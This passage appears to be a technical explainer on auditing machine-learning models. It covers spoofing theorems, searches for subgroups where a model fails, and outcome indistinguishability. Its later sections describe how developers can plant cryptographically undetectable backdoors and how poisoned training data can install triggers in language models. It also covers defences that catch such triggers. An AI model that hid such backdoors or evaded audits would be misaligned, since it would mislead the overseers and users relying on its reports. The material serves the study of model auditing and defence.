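2. It computes some permanents one size up. Each permanent of size m is a sum over the m entries of the first row, and each term needs one permanent of size m − 1.
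3. It tries every short program to see whether any can compute permanents of the new size within the time limit, given those solved examples. If one can, the source uses that program to climb another step.
4. It stops at the first size where no program succeeds.

At that size the auditor can't compute the permanents, but the developer can compute each one from m smaller permanents. A fast program might still get the permanent right for most matrices of this size, so each entry in the list combines binary digits from about n^(1/4) different permanents. The entry is 1 if an odd number of those digits are ones. Someone who guessed each digit independently with 90% accuracy would get a combination of 20 digits right only 50.6% of the time.

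Here the inputs must specify the matrices for each entry. The sample as a whole almost certainly contains all of them, so the auditor can still construct new valid inputs. The list is shorter, with about n^(a+1/4) entries, or 4,096 for 1,024 examples. A spoofed list of that length would be right on about 61% of inputs, and this share falls towards 50% as n grows.

The theorem holds whether permanents are easy or hard to compute, but nobody knows which of the two constructions works, because nobody knows which case is true. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that circuits using only addition and multiplication need more than polynomially many steps to compute the permanent. This doesn't settle the question because, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, such circuits could be much weaker than ordinary computers, so a fast program for permanents could still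 exist. Few researchers expect one, because a fast deterministic program would prove that P = NP. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. Permanents are therefore probably hard, and the list of a million entries belongs to the easy case.

### How large n has to be

The words "for infinitely many values of n" come from the hard case. If no polynomial-time program computes permanents of every size, each program must fail at infinitely many sizes, but it may succeed at all the others. One audit might fail at only one size in a trillion, and another might fail at different sizes. In the easy case, the guarantee covers every n beyond some point.

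That point comes only at very large n. In both cases, the data source considers only programs of at most ln(ln n) bits, so that it has time to try them all. Even a one-byte program is included only when n has about 1,295 digits. The source could try longer programs, but the number of programs doubles with every extra bit, so in polynomial time it can only cover programs whose length is proportional to the logarithm of n. The example with 1,024 samples therefore illustrates the construction, without showing that a real auditor would fail at that size.

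The developer's search is also impractical, even though it runs in polynomial time. If the auditor's limit is n² steps, just enough to read the list once, the construction has n¹² possible keys. At n = 1,024, the auditor gets about a million steps, while the developer may have to search up to 2¹²⁰ keys, or about 10³⁶. AI companies have far more computing power than their auditors, but the gap is not nearly that large.

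A cleverer proof might bring these numbers down, but Moitra and colleagues explain why it could not easily remove the limit on the auditor's time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An auditor could check every possible input in turn, working out the correct answer and counting the model's mistakes. This would take an enormous amount of time but little memory, because the auditor can erase each input before starting on the next. If P = PSPACE, the auditor could get the same count in polynomial time, and no developer could spoof an auditor who could use any polynomial amount of time. A proof of strong spoofing without assumptions would therefore also prove that P ≠ PSPACE, which is another open problem.

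### What follows for real models

Both theorems have the form "there is a data source and a developer such that...". Each proof constructs its own data source, with inputs signed or answers computed in a way that suits the proof. Patients' records carry no such signatures. A developer might still be able to spoof a model of drug responses, but neither theorem establishes that.

The developer is also trying to deceive, which Moitra and colleagues call an "extreme scenario", though they suggest motives. A drug company might publish a model that gives wrong advice for certain patients, then sell those patients another drug. A carmaker might release an image classifier that fails in rare weather, use a different one in its own cars, and let the resulting accidents damage its competitors. In the theorems, the developer writes the bad model on purpose, as an obfuscated program or a doctored list.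 The theorems do not imply that ordinary training produces such models. Whether someone can use training to install hidden behaviour is a separate question.

The theorems also give no reason to suspect any particular company. The even odds between a good and a bad model are part of the definition. Suppose a regulator believes that one developer in 1,000 would sell a spoofed model. If a model passes a test that cannot detect spoofing, the regulator should still believe that the chance it is spoofed is one in 1,000.

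If its assumptions hold, the strong theorem rules out an efficient all-purpose test that needs no fresh cases. To work without fresh cases, an efficient test has to use something particular about the model, the data or the developer.

### Guarantees computed from the weights

This matters for research that tries to guarantee a network's accuracy from its weights. One family of results uses the product of the layers' *spectral norms*. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. If three layers have norms of 2, 3 and 1.5, the product is 9, so a change of 0.1 in the input moves the output by at most 0.9, provided that nothing between the layers stretches it further. A small product limits how much the output can change from one training example to the next, and mathematicians have used this limit to derive upper bounds on the error rate on new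 inputs.

Moitra and colleagues ask whether some efficiently computable function of the weights always controls that error rate. Their strong theorem implies that none does. Suppose an auditor has a formula B, computable in polynomial time from a model and its training sample, that gives a valid upper bound on every model's error rate except on rare unlucky samples. For the half-right model, B must be at least 50%. Checking whether B is below 50% is an efficient test, and no efficient test can distinguish the accurate model from the half-right one. So B must almost always be at least 50% for the accurate model too, which makes the bound correct but useless.

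Such bounds can still be useful. If a valid bound is 3%, the model's error rate is at most 3%, no matter who built it or why. The theorem only rules out a formula that is valid for all models and also low for all accurate ones. A developer could train a model to have a low bound in order to convince a regulator, and a regulator could treat a high bound as a reason to ask for fresh cases. A customer with black-box access cannot compute the bound, because the formula requires the weights.

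### Where cases or answers are scarce

For most uses of a commercial language model, an auditor can collect new questions and pay experts to answer them, so neither theorem applies. In some fields that is much harder.

Rare diseases are an example of scarce inputs. Suppose a disease strikes one person in a million each year in a country of 60 million people. A regulator could collect 20 fresh cases in four months, which is enough to catch a model that guesses. Measuring an accuracy near 94% to within one percentage point would require about 2,200 cases, which would take 37 years to collect.

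An auditor testing long-range forecasts can find plenty of inputs but has to wait years for the answers. Anyone can list the bridges that are standing today, but if a model predicts which of them will need major repairs within 20 years, the auditor can't fully score it until 2046. The auditor could ask about bridges as they were in 2006, but those outcomes are on record, and the model may have trained on them.

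Research problems can be worse still, because finding the answer may take as much work as the research itself. But an auditor can sometimes check answers without knowing them, and the proof of the weak theorem contains a neat example. While climbing from one matrix size to the next, the data source has to decide whether a candidate program really computes permanents. It does this by checking relations that correct answers must satisfy. For any two 2 × 2 matrices M and N, let p₀, p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the permanents of M, M + N, M + 2N and M + 3N. Then

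p₀ − 3p₁ + 3p₂ − p₃ = 0.

If M has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and N has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the four permanents are 10, 16, 24 and 34, and the sum is 10 − 48 + 72 − 34 = 0. If a program returned 25 instead of 24, the sum would be 3. The data source combines checks like this one with the rule that links the permanent of a matrix to those of matrices one size smaller. Moitra and colleagues prove that a program that is wrong on at least one in 24m² random matrices of size m is almost certain to fail the combined test.

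This is a black-box audit that needs no answer key beyond the 1 × 1 case. It doesn't help the auditor in the theorem, because the spoofed model returns a single bit about a fixed list of matrices and cannot take related matrices as input. But it might help with a real model when known rules link the correct answers.

In mathematics, a model can also supply a proof along with its answer. Aaronson notes that the two proofs about the permanent came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A reader can accept such a theorem without trusting the model. But checking one proof does not measure how often the model would be right on other problems. If a model gives only its opinion on whether an unproved conjecture is true, the reader has no proof to check.

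### What recent discoveries do to the assumptions

Advances in code-breaking could undermine the strong theorem, but not the weak one. Moitra and colleagues relied on a version of Jain, Lin and Sahai's obfuscator that needed four assumptions. The later version needs three. It drops the assumption that it is hard to solve linear equations that each contain a small error, which was the only one about *lattices* (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

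So the lattice results that Anthropic published in November 2026 do not affect the best-supported obfuscator. The main result is a faster quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes them efficient to use. When the rank, or number of repeating blocks, is fixed, the algorithm's running time is roughly n to the power log n, only slightly more than polynomial. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. The panel takes the work as evidence in favour of unstructured lattices. The results could affect the quantum-resistant obfuscators that researchers are trying to build from lattices, but apparently only designs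 that use structured lattices.

In October 2026 OpenAI produced a result with wider reach in principle by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. CIRG mentions that the refutation has led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, a derivation that ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Smart (2026) gives a running time of about 2 to the power N/√(log N), where N is the size of the encoded problem.

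The security proof for obfuscation assumes that attackers running in time 2 to the power Nᵋ, for some small fixed ε, cannot solve the underlying problems. Ignoring constants, the new attack takes 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ steps for N = 65,536 instead of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, but with ε = 1/2 the proof only requires that attackers fail with 2²⁵⁶ steps. An attack this slow would therefore not contradict the assumption, even if somebody adapted it to the problems that obfuscation uses. The new attack has no practical effect either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

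Martin adds that the British official who confirmed an undisclosed discovery in December would not say whether it involves quantum computers. An attack by ordinary computers on the elliptic-curve groups behind the Diffie-Hellman problem would do the most damage, because it could break both the best-supported obfuscator and Lysyanskaya's signatures.

For now, obfuscation is too slow to use, which matters more than any of this. Ethereum founder Vitalik (2026) writes in *Obfuscation (Part II)* that the most conservative obfuscators would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer design called diamond iO is much faster, though still infeasible, and relies on less tested assumptions. A developer who keeps the code secret doesn't need obfuscation, because the spoof works with ordinary signatures, which run in a fraction of a second.

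## Finding the groups of inputs on which an accurate model fails

Even with plenty of fresh cases, a good average can hide a small group of inputs on which the model fails, like the strings beginning with 00 in the digit task. Suppose a model is right on 95% of inputs from D, but on only half of a group that makes up 2% of them. It is then right on 95.9% of the rest. A test of 1,000 random cases will include about 20 from the group, and the model will get about 10 of those wrong, along with about 40 of the others. Raising accuracy on the group to 95.9% would raise the average by less than one point, so nobody will spot the problem from the average.

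If someone names the group in advance, a rough check takes only ten cases from it. An auditor who flags the group at three or more mistakes has a 94.5% chance of flagging one on which the model is 50% accurate, and a less than 1% chance of flagging one on which it is 95.9% accurate. If the group makes up 2% of inputs, the auditor needs about 785 random cases to have a 95% chance of getting ten from it. Estimating the model's accuracy on the group to within ten points takes 185 cases from the group by Hoeffding's inequality, or about 9,250 random ones. An auditor who can sample the group directly, for instance by asking a hospital for the records of patients over 80, needs only the 185.

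### Searching many groups at once

Auditors usually aren't told which group a model fails on. They have some description of each case and suspect that the mistakes cluster somewhere. Checking one attribute at a time may miss the cluster. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a classifier that accepts only black men and white women, in a population where race and sex are independent and evenly split. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women.

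Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) describe a real dispute of this kind in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*. Five Black women sued General Motors over its seniority system, but the court would not let them sue on behalf of Black women specifically, partly because the judge worried that protected classes would proliferate.

The more groups an auditor checks, the more of them will look bad by luck. If a model is 95% accurate on each of 1,000 groups and the auditor tests 20 cases from each, the model will score 80% or less on about 16 of the groups.

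The simplest correction is the *union bound*: the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. For K groups with at least m test cases each, Hoeffding's inequality then gives

Pr[ some group's measured accuracy is off by t or more ] ≤ 2K·exp(−2mt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives m = ln(40K) / (2t²). The table uses a margin of ten points. Each group is defined by requiring, excluding or ignoring each yes-or-no attribute. The last column assumes a computer that checks a billion groups per second.

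| Family of groups | Number of groups | Cases needed from each group | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named group | 1 | 185 | None to speak of |
| Up to three of 20 attributes | 9,920 | 645 | 10 microseconds |
| Any combination of 20 attributes | 3.5 billion | 1,284 | 3.5 seconds |
| Any combination of 50 attributes | 7 × 10²³ | 2,931 | 23 million years |

The number of cases needed grows very slowly with the number of groups, because it depends on the logarithm of that number. For groups that make up 2% of D, even the last row requires only about 147,000 random cases.

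The auditor has to choose the family of groups to test before seeing the results. Otherwise, as Kearns and colleagues point out, one could accuse any imperfect model of failing the group made up of the people it got wrong. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The mayor could complain that 80% was far too high for the two sunny days, but nobody could have picked out those days in advance.

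The union bound limits the chance of even one false alarm, so it can miss real problems. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but, under suitable conditions, limits their expected share of the flagged groups to a chosen level q, such as 10%. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most qr/K, and flags the groups with the r smallest p-values. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) instead uses the bootstrap, which resamples the auditor's data to see how much the results vary by chance. This method works for any black-box model and can cover infinitely many groups at once. It can also certify groups on which the model performs well enough.

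Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show what happens without such a correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 59 of 115 questions wrong in their sample from LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents. A standard search tool found groups of questions with error rates of 85% to 93%. They then tested 34 properties of the questions on one part of the sample. For 20 of these properties, error rates with and without the property differed by at least ten percentage points. Only one of the 20 passed an ordinary significance test, and none passed after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The gap for the property that passed the ordinary test shrank from 36 points to 5 on the questions held back for checking.

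The model's mistakes may still have followed a pattern. A sample of 115 questions is enough for a rough average but far too small for a search through dozens of groups. In simulations with samples of this size, Repantis and colleagues' method confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 4% of the time, and it became reliable only when the difference reached about 46 points.

### Why the search is hard

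With 50 attributes, the auditor can collect enough data but can't check every combination. A cleverer search might skip most of them. Kearns et al. and Hébert-Johnson et al. independently proved that finding such a search is as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, a well-known problem in learning theory.

In that problem, the learner gets examples with yes-or-no labels and a family of simple rules. No rule has to fit the labels perfectly, but if one does noticeably better than guessing, the learner must find a rule that also does better than guessing, though perhaps by less.

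The connection is easiest to see when the labels are "mistake" and "correct". Suppose we sample cases for the model from the start of this section so that half are mistakes. The bad group contains 20% of the model's mistakes but only about 1% of its correct answers. So a rule that labels every case in the group "mistake" and every other case "correct" is right on 20% of the mistakes and about 99% of the correct answers, or about 59.5% of the sample. Any group with an unusually high error rate gives a rule that beats guessing. Conversely, any rule that beats guessing picks out a group in which mistakes are unusually common. An efficient method for either problem therefore gives an efficient method for the other.

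Kearns and colleagues prove this for acceptance rates and for false positives (the share of true "no" cases that a model classifies as "yes"). They measure a violation by multiplying the group's size by the gap between its rate and the overall rate, because no auditor can measure the rate in a tiny group.

Agnostic learning is hard even for simple rules, such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Under standard assumptions, there are data distributions for which no polynomial-time auditor can always find a violation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues study the related task of training a model whose predictions are reliable in every group. They show that, under cryptographic assumptions, the training time must in general grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

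Finding mistreated groups can be hard even when the data is very well behaved. Hsu and colleagues studied the case where every attribute follows a bell curve. They define groups as *half-spaces*, each containing everyone whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is zero, so that every group is half of the population, they give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed precision. For arbitrary thresholds, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee anything useful, and that even determining whether any mistreated group exists is hard, assuming that it is hard to solve linear equations with small random errors.

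The auditor in these theorems is much better off than the one in the spoofing theorem, because they can draw as many fresh cases with answers as they like. Once somebody points out the bad group, a few hundred cases are enough to confirm it. The results also describe the worst case. Learning algorithms routinely succeed on problems that are hard in theory, and the equivalence means an auditor can use the same algorithms to look for bad groups. Kearns and colleagues did this with linear regression on data about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes, and found that standard training methods produce violations in subgroups. But a search that finds nothing does not guarantee that no bad group exists.

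### Judging a model by a stated family of tests

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) includes this dependence on the search in its definition of a good model. It covers models that predict probabilities, such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years. We can observe whether the patient survived, but not whether the chance was really 70%. The definition is therefore based on whether a test can tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the model's probabilities.

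Draw a random person i. Let o be the real outcome (1 or 0), and let õ be the toss of a coin that lands on 1 with the predicted probability. The model is *outcome indistinguishable* for a family of tests, up to an error ε, if every test A in the family satisfies

| Pr[ A(i, o) = 1 ] − Pr[ A(i, õ) = 1 ] | ≤ ε.

This is the distinguishing advantage from cryptography, applied to outcomes. Suppose half of all patients carry a gene that gives them a 90% chance of survival, the other half have a 50% chance, and the model predicts 70% for everyone. A test based only on survival can't distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones, because 70% of patients survive in both. A test that outputs 1 for carriers who survive will do so for 45% of real cases and 35% of simulated ones. If ε is 0.05, the model passes when the family contains only the first test and fails when it also contains the second.

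Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access, using a medical board that audits a survival model:

| Level | What the board gets | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Patients' files, each with a real or simulated outcome | Multiaccuracy |
| Sample access | The same, plus the model's prediction for each patient | Multicalibration |
| Oracle access | The same, plus answers to queries about any patient, real or invented | Black-box access |
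| Code access | The model's full code | White-box access |

*Multiaccuracy* requires the average prediction to be close to the share of positive outcomes in every group in a stated family. *Multicalibration* requires this for each predicted value within each group. For example, among the members of a group whom the model gives a 90% chance of survival, about 90% must survive.

Suppose the model detects the gene but reverses its effect, predicting a 50% chance of survival for carriers and 90% for everyone else. If the only groups in the family are men and women, and the gene is equally common in both, the model satisfies multiaccuracy because it predicts 70% on average for each sex and 70% of each survive. But it fails multicalibration because only half of the patients with a predicted chance of 90% survive.

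Dwork and colleagues prove that, at the first two levels, some model of size about s/ε² passes all the tests of size s, however complicated the real outcomes are. Passing can be much harder when the tests can query the model. If a certain counting problem on networks is as hard as researchers believe, then in some cases any model that passes must take far longer to run than the tests do. A test with queries can use the model's answers to easier cases to check its answers to harder ones, much as one can check a program that computes matrix permanents against its answers for smaller matrices. Dwork and colleagues take this as a scientific argument that auditors should at least be able to query a model, not just see its past predictions.

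Even so, a model can pass every efficient test and still give everyone the wrong probability. Suppose that a fixed rule decides each person's outcome, that half the outcomes are positive, and that no efficient algorithm can predict them better than chance. A model that predicts 50% for everyone will pass, although each person's true probability is either 0% or 100%. Nobody with limited computing time could do better, but the model is useless for deciding whom to treat.

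Passing therefore certifies a model only relative to the tests used. An accurate certificate would state those tests, as in "measured accuracy is at least 90%, to within ten points, on every group that is defined by up to three of these 20 attributes and makes up at least 2% of applications". An auditor could justify that statement with the second row of the table above, but the statement would not cover a group that depends on a twenty-first attribute.

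The same idea applies to language models. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that a model trained to predict the next token well enough produces text that no recurrent neural network of limited size can distinguish from the training distribution over a stretch of k tokens. This guarantees good imitation, so if people often get a question wrong in the training text, the model will get it wrong too.

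### Automated search by query alone

No method works in every case, so each search has to be judged by how well it does in practice. *ProbeLLM* (2026) presents a program that adapts its questions to a language model's earlier mistakes and sorts the failures into recurring types. The program found a much broader range of failures than fixed benchmarks do, but its questions are not a random sample from D.

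Language models can also run the search. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained a small neural network on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They had falsified the data to omit many deaths among women farmers over 65, who were about 4% of patients. The network underestimated that group's risk of death by enough to turn a 50% risk into 17%.

GPT-6 Astra then had to find any groups whose predicted risk was out of line with their other characteristics. With a tool that ran its code and returned only the network's predictions, it identified the group exactly in all three runs, and it raised no false alarms in three runs on an unbiased network. Access to the weights did not improve its results. A simple script that tried every combination of up to three yes-or-no attributes, with an optional age limit, also found the group in under a second, but set the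 age limit at 70.

In a larger study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from 19,435 real patients in a stroke trial. They made three flawed copies of each, so that 24 of the 32 models had one planted flaw. Some copies predicted too low a risk for a subgroup of 6% to 13% of patients. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or made the risk jump at an arbitrary threshold, such as a certain age. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times by querying it, without knowing which ones had flaws.

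The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each audited model always agreed, so this amounts to 23 of 24 flaws, with a 95% interval for the success rate of 80% to 99%. It missed the smallest of the reversed risk factors. A script written for the purpose found all 24, but whoever wrote it knew which three kinds of flaw to look for. The language model's instructions also named those three kinds, so the study doesn't show how well the language model would find an unfamiliar kind.

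False alarms were a bigger problem. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed a check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these described something real but small, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that the follow-up analysis could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. Auditing from the weights has a similar weakness. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks but cleared only two of five healthy ones.

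These audits compare a model's predictions with one another and with medical knowledge, but not with patient outcomes, which an auditor needs to tell whether an odd prediction is a mistake or a discovery. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight models without planted flaws, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk more than expected. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs.

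The clinical models also take about 25 named inputs, so there is an obvious set of groups to search. A general-purpose language model takes any text, so someone first has to decide which properties of the text to record. The planted flaws were also large and visible in ordinary patients, unlike a flaw that appears only when an input contains a secret key.

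## Models that are accurate on average and wrong on chosen inputs

Suppose the developer of a bank's loan model secretly makes it approve 100 friends, whatever they put on the form. If 10 million people might apply, a test of 1,000 random applications has about a 1% chance of including one of the friends. But an auditor who suspected a particular person could expose this by submitting an application in that person's name that should clearly be rejected.

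Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version that is much harder to detect. The developer of a bank's loan-approval model sells a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells any paying applicant how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the loan. Finding these changes requires a secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the bank cannot discover this vulnerability by testing the model, although it can still measure the model's average accuracy.

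### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor for an honest training method as a second method that returns a model together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the model's answer to an ordinary input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if models from the two methods are computationally indistinguishable to tests that can only query them, and *white-box undetectable* if this holds even for tests that can see every weight. Black-box undetectability is the weaker property, but it is enough to hide a backdoor from a customer who can only query a closed model.

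### The argument from signatures

If one-way functions exist, every training method has a black-box undetectable backdoor. The proof uses an altered model whose answers differ from the original's only on inputs that contain a valid digital signature made with the developer's private key. If an auditor's test could tell the two models apart, at least one of its queries would have to get different answers from them, and that query would contain a valid signature the developer never made. Anyone could then forge a signature by running the test and checking each query against the public key, but a secure signature scheme rules this out.

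The argument holds even if the auditor has the original model for comparison, which no real auditor would, and even if they have the altered model's code. Someone who reads the code may notice that it checks signatures, so the backdoor is not white-box undetectable, but they still can't find an input that triggers it. Seeing triggering inputs that paying customers have used doesn't help anyone produce new ones. Further training doesn't reliably remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any neural network can be rewritten as an equivalent one that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, leaves unchanged.

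### What the theorem leaves intact

The same argument guarantees that the altered model is accurate. Suppose the original were 94% accurate on D and the altered model only 90%. The two would disagree on at least 4% of inputs from D, and 100 random inputs would have a 98% chance of including one. That input would contain a valid signature, so anyone could forge signatures by drawing random inputs. The models must therefore disagree on only a negligible share of D, and the bank's measurement of average accuracy is correct for both.

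This also holds for any subgroup the auditor can sample. If the altered model did noticeably worse on applicants over 60, someone could forge signatures by sampling applicants over 60.

The theorem does rule out certifying that a model is right on every input. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong, and a model is *robust* if it has none. For any training method that always produces robust models, including one not yet invented, there is an altered method whose models have an adversarial example for every input. No efficient black-box test can tell the two kinds of model apart, so a test that accepts the robust models must accept the altered ones almost as often. An auditor can still prove that a model is not robust by finding one adversarial example.

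### How this differs from spoofing

Both this theorem and the strong spoofing theorem of Moitra and colleagues use signatures. In spoofing, every valid input carries a signature, so the auditor cannot produce new test cases. With a backdoor, only the inputs that trigger it are signed, so the auditor can draw as many ordinary inputs as they like.

| | Spoofed model | Model with an undetectable backdoor |
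|---|---|---|
| Population accuracy | About 50%, though the model looks perfect | Practically the same as the honest model's |
| Inputs it gets wrong because of the tampering | Half of all valid inputs | Inputs that someone made with the key |
| Who holds the private key | The data source | The developer |
| Effect of 20 fresh random cases | They almost certainly expose it | They reveal nothing |
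| Who runs into the errors | Ordinary customers, by chance | Whoever the key holder chooses |
| What the auditor cannot certify | Average accuracy, without new cases | Correctness or robustness on every input |

A backdoored model is as accurate in deployment as it was in the bank's tests if no one uses the key, but it can be much less accurate if many applicants buy the service. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a spoofed model is useless outside its training data, so it is unclear how anyone could repair it. A backdoored model, by contrast, is right on almost all inputs, and some of the defences below depend on that.

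### When the auditor has the weights

In some kinds of model, a backdoor can be undetectable even to an auditor who has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for *random-feature* models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random numbers, so that training adjusts only the output layer. The developer can run the agreed training method on the agreed data and plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. For one type of network, this backdoor is white-box undetectable if certain problems on general lattices are hard. For a second type, it is white-box undetectable if a problem about finding hidden patterns in data is hard.

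These results allow for a slow test that succeeds. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover deeper networks and tests of any speed, under three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed matrix of random numbers from a bell curve, which compresses n input values to a much smaller number m.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than a limited factor.
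- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

No test, however slow, then has an advantage of more than about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million inputs (n) compressed to 100 values (m), this limit is 1%. That advantage is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and an efficient test can roughly achieve it. The model's accuracy changes by at most the same amount.

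Unlike the backdoor in the loan model, this one lets the key holder change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which could let a forged picture pass as a match for a real one. Honestly trained models of this kind also have such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently if standard lattice problems are hard. A dishonest developer knows how to produce them. An auditor has almost nothing to find in the weights, because the main difference between the backdoored model and an honestly trained one is what the developer knows.

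We can conclude little about small networks from the guarantee. Bogdanov and colleagues built a demonstration that compresses pictures of clothing from 784 pixels to 256 values, and √(256/784) is 0.57. They leave exact estimates for particular sizes to future work. The theorem doesn't cover the large language models that companies sell, because those models don't have a frozen random first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues mention other work that uses obfuscation to plant white-box backdoors in language models, but in that work even the honest models must contain obfuscated programs.

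### Backdoors that enter through training data

In all these constructions, the attacker writes part of the model or picks its random numbers. Many attacks in practice use *poisoning* instead, in which the attacker adds examples to the training data and the model learns the backdoor through ordinary training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor installed this way cannot have the same protection if the secret rule affects training only through the examples' labels.

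Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. The attacker uses V to label a sample of inputs, then trains a model on them to respond only to triggers, including new ones. If this works, the training procedure has learned V. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognizes triggers equally well. If V is too hard to learn from examples, the defender and the attacker both fail, because the attacker's model won't respond correctly to new triggers either.

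Kaneko tested this on four open language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply all 16 numbers by secret weights, add the products, and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The attacker and the defender each trained on 10,000 triggers, along with other inputs. Guessing would score 50%.

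| Rule | Attacker's model on new inputs | Defender's model on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Hard | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the hard rule, the attackers' models scored 82% to 87% on their own training examples, so they had memorized many of them without learning the rule. Ordinary training failed on the rule, but with only 16 numbers, some other algorithm might succeed. Kaneko also tried three published attacks. The attackers' and defenders' accuracy was 86% and 84% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a pattern of word choice.

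The defender first needs examples of triggers, and the theorem does not provide a way to find them. In practice they might come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from an investigation after an attack. Kaneko tested an existing tool that uses the weights to guess likely triggers. In these tests, a text was a trigger only if it contained all of several secret phrases. With one or two phrases, the tool worked about as well as true labels, but with ten, most runs did not reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. A customer with black-box access is worse off because they do not have the weights. They can label any input by sending it to the model, but if one ordinary input in a billion is a trigger, they would need about a billion queries to find one.

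Kaneko's result is most useful to an honest developer who worries about outsiders tampering with the training data. It is little help to a bank that distrusts the developer, because the developer can also edit the weights or choose the random numbers. Reconstructing the rule is also a different task from detecting or removing a backdoor.

### Catching a trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to find the backdoor in advance if they can recognize a trigger when someone submits it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

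1. The attacker picks a distribution D and an original model f from a known class of models.
2. A random draw from D picks the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second model from the same class, which disagrees with f on the trigger and on at most a share ε of D.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or the altered model and the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could make the roles of the original and altered models symmetrical, and the defender could not tell which was which.

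A defender with unlimited time can relearn the task from the model's own answers. In the digit task from the start, suppose someone alters the model that adds digits so that it is wrong on 100 of the 10,000 strings, including 2718. The defender knows that the right answer depends on whether some subset of the four digits adds up to an even number, which leaves 16 possible rules. The model's answers on 20 random strings almost always single out one rule, and there is an 82% chance that none of those answers is altered. The defender learns a rule from each of 25 separate samples and takes a majority vote among the rules, which goes wrong less than once in 1,000 attempts. The majority answer for 2718 is "even" but the model's answer is "odd", so the defender rejects the input.

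How well this works in general depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can be almost certain of winning exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. For a network with a trillion weights, the backdoor might have to affect far less than one input in a trillion. A signature-based backdoor does affect that small a share of inputs, but the general method takes exponential time.

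A defender limited to polynomial time has an efficient defence if models in the class are efficiently learnable from examples. For decision trees, there is a defence that needs even less computation when inputs are random strings of yes-or-no answers. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about one random input in 1,000 passes through 20 or more questions. An alteration that affects very few inputs has to be at the end of a long path, so the defender can reject any input that takes one. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size programs, even when the defender has the full code and the trigger.

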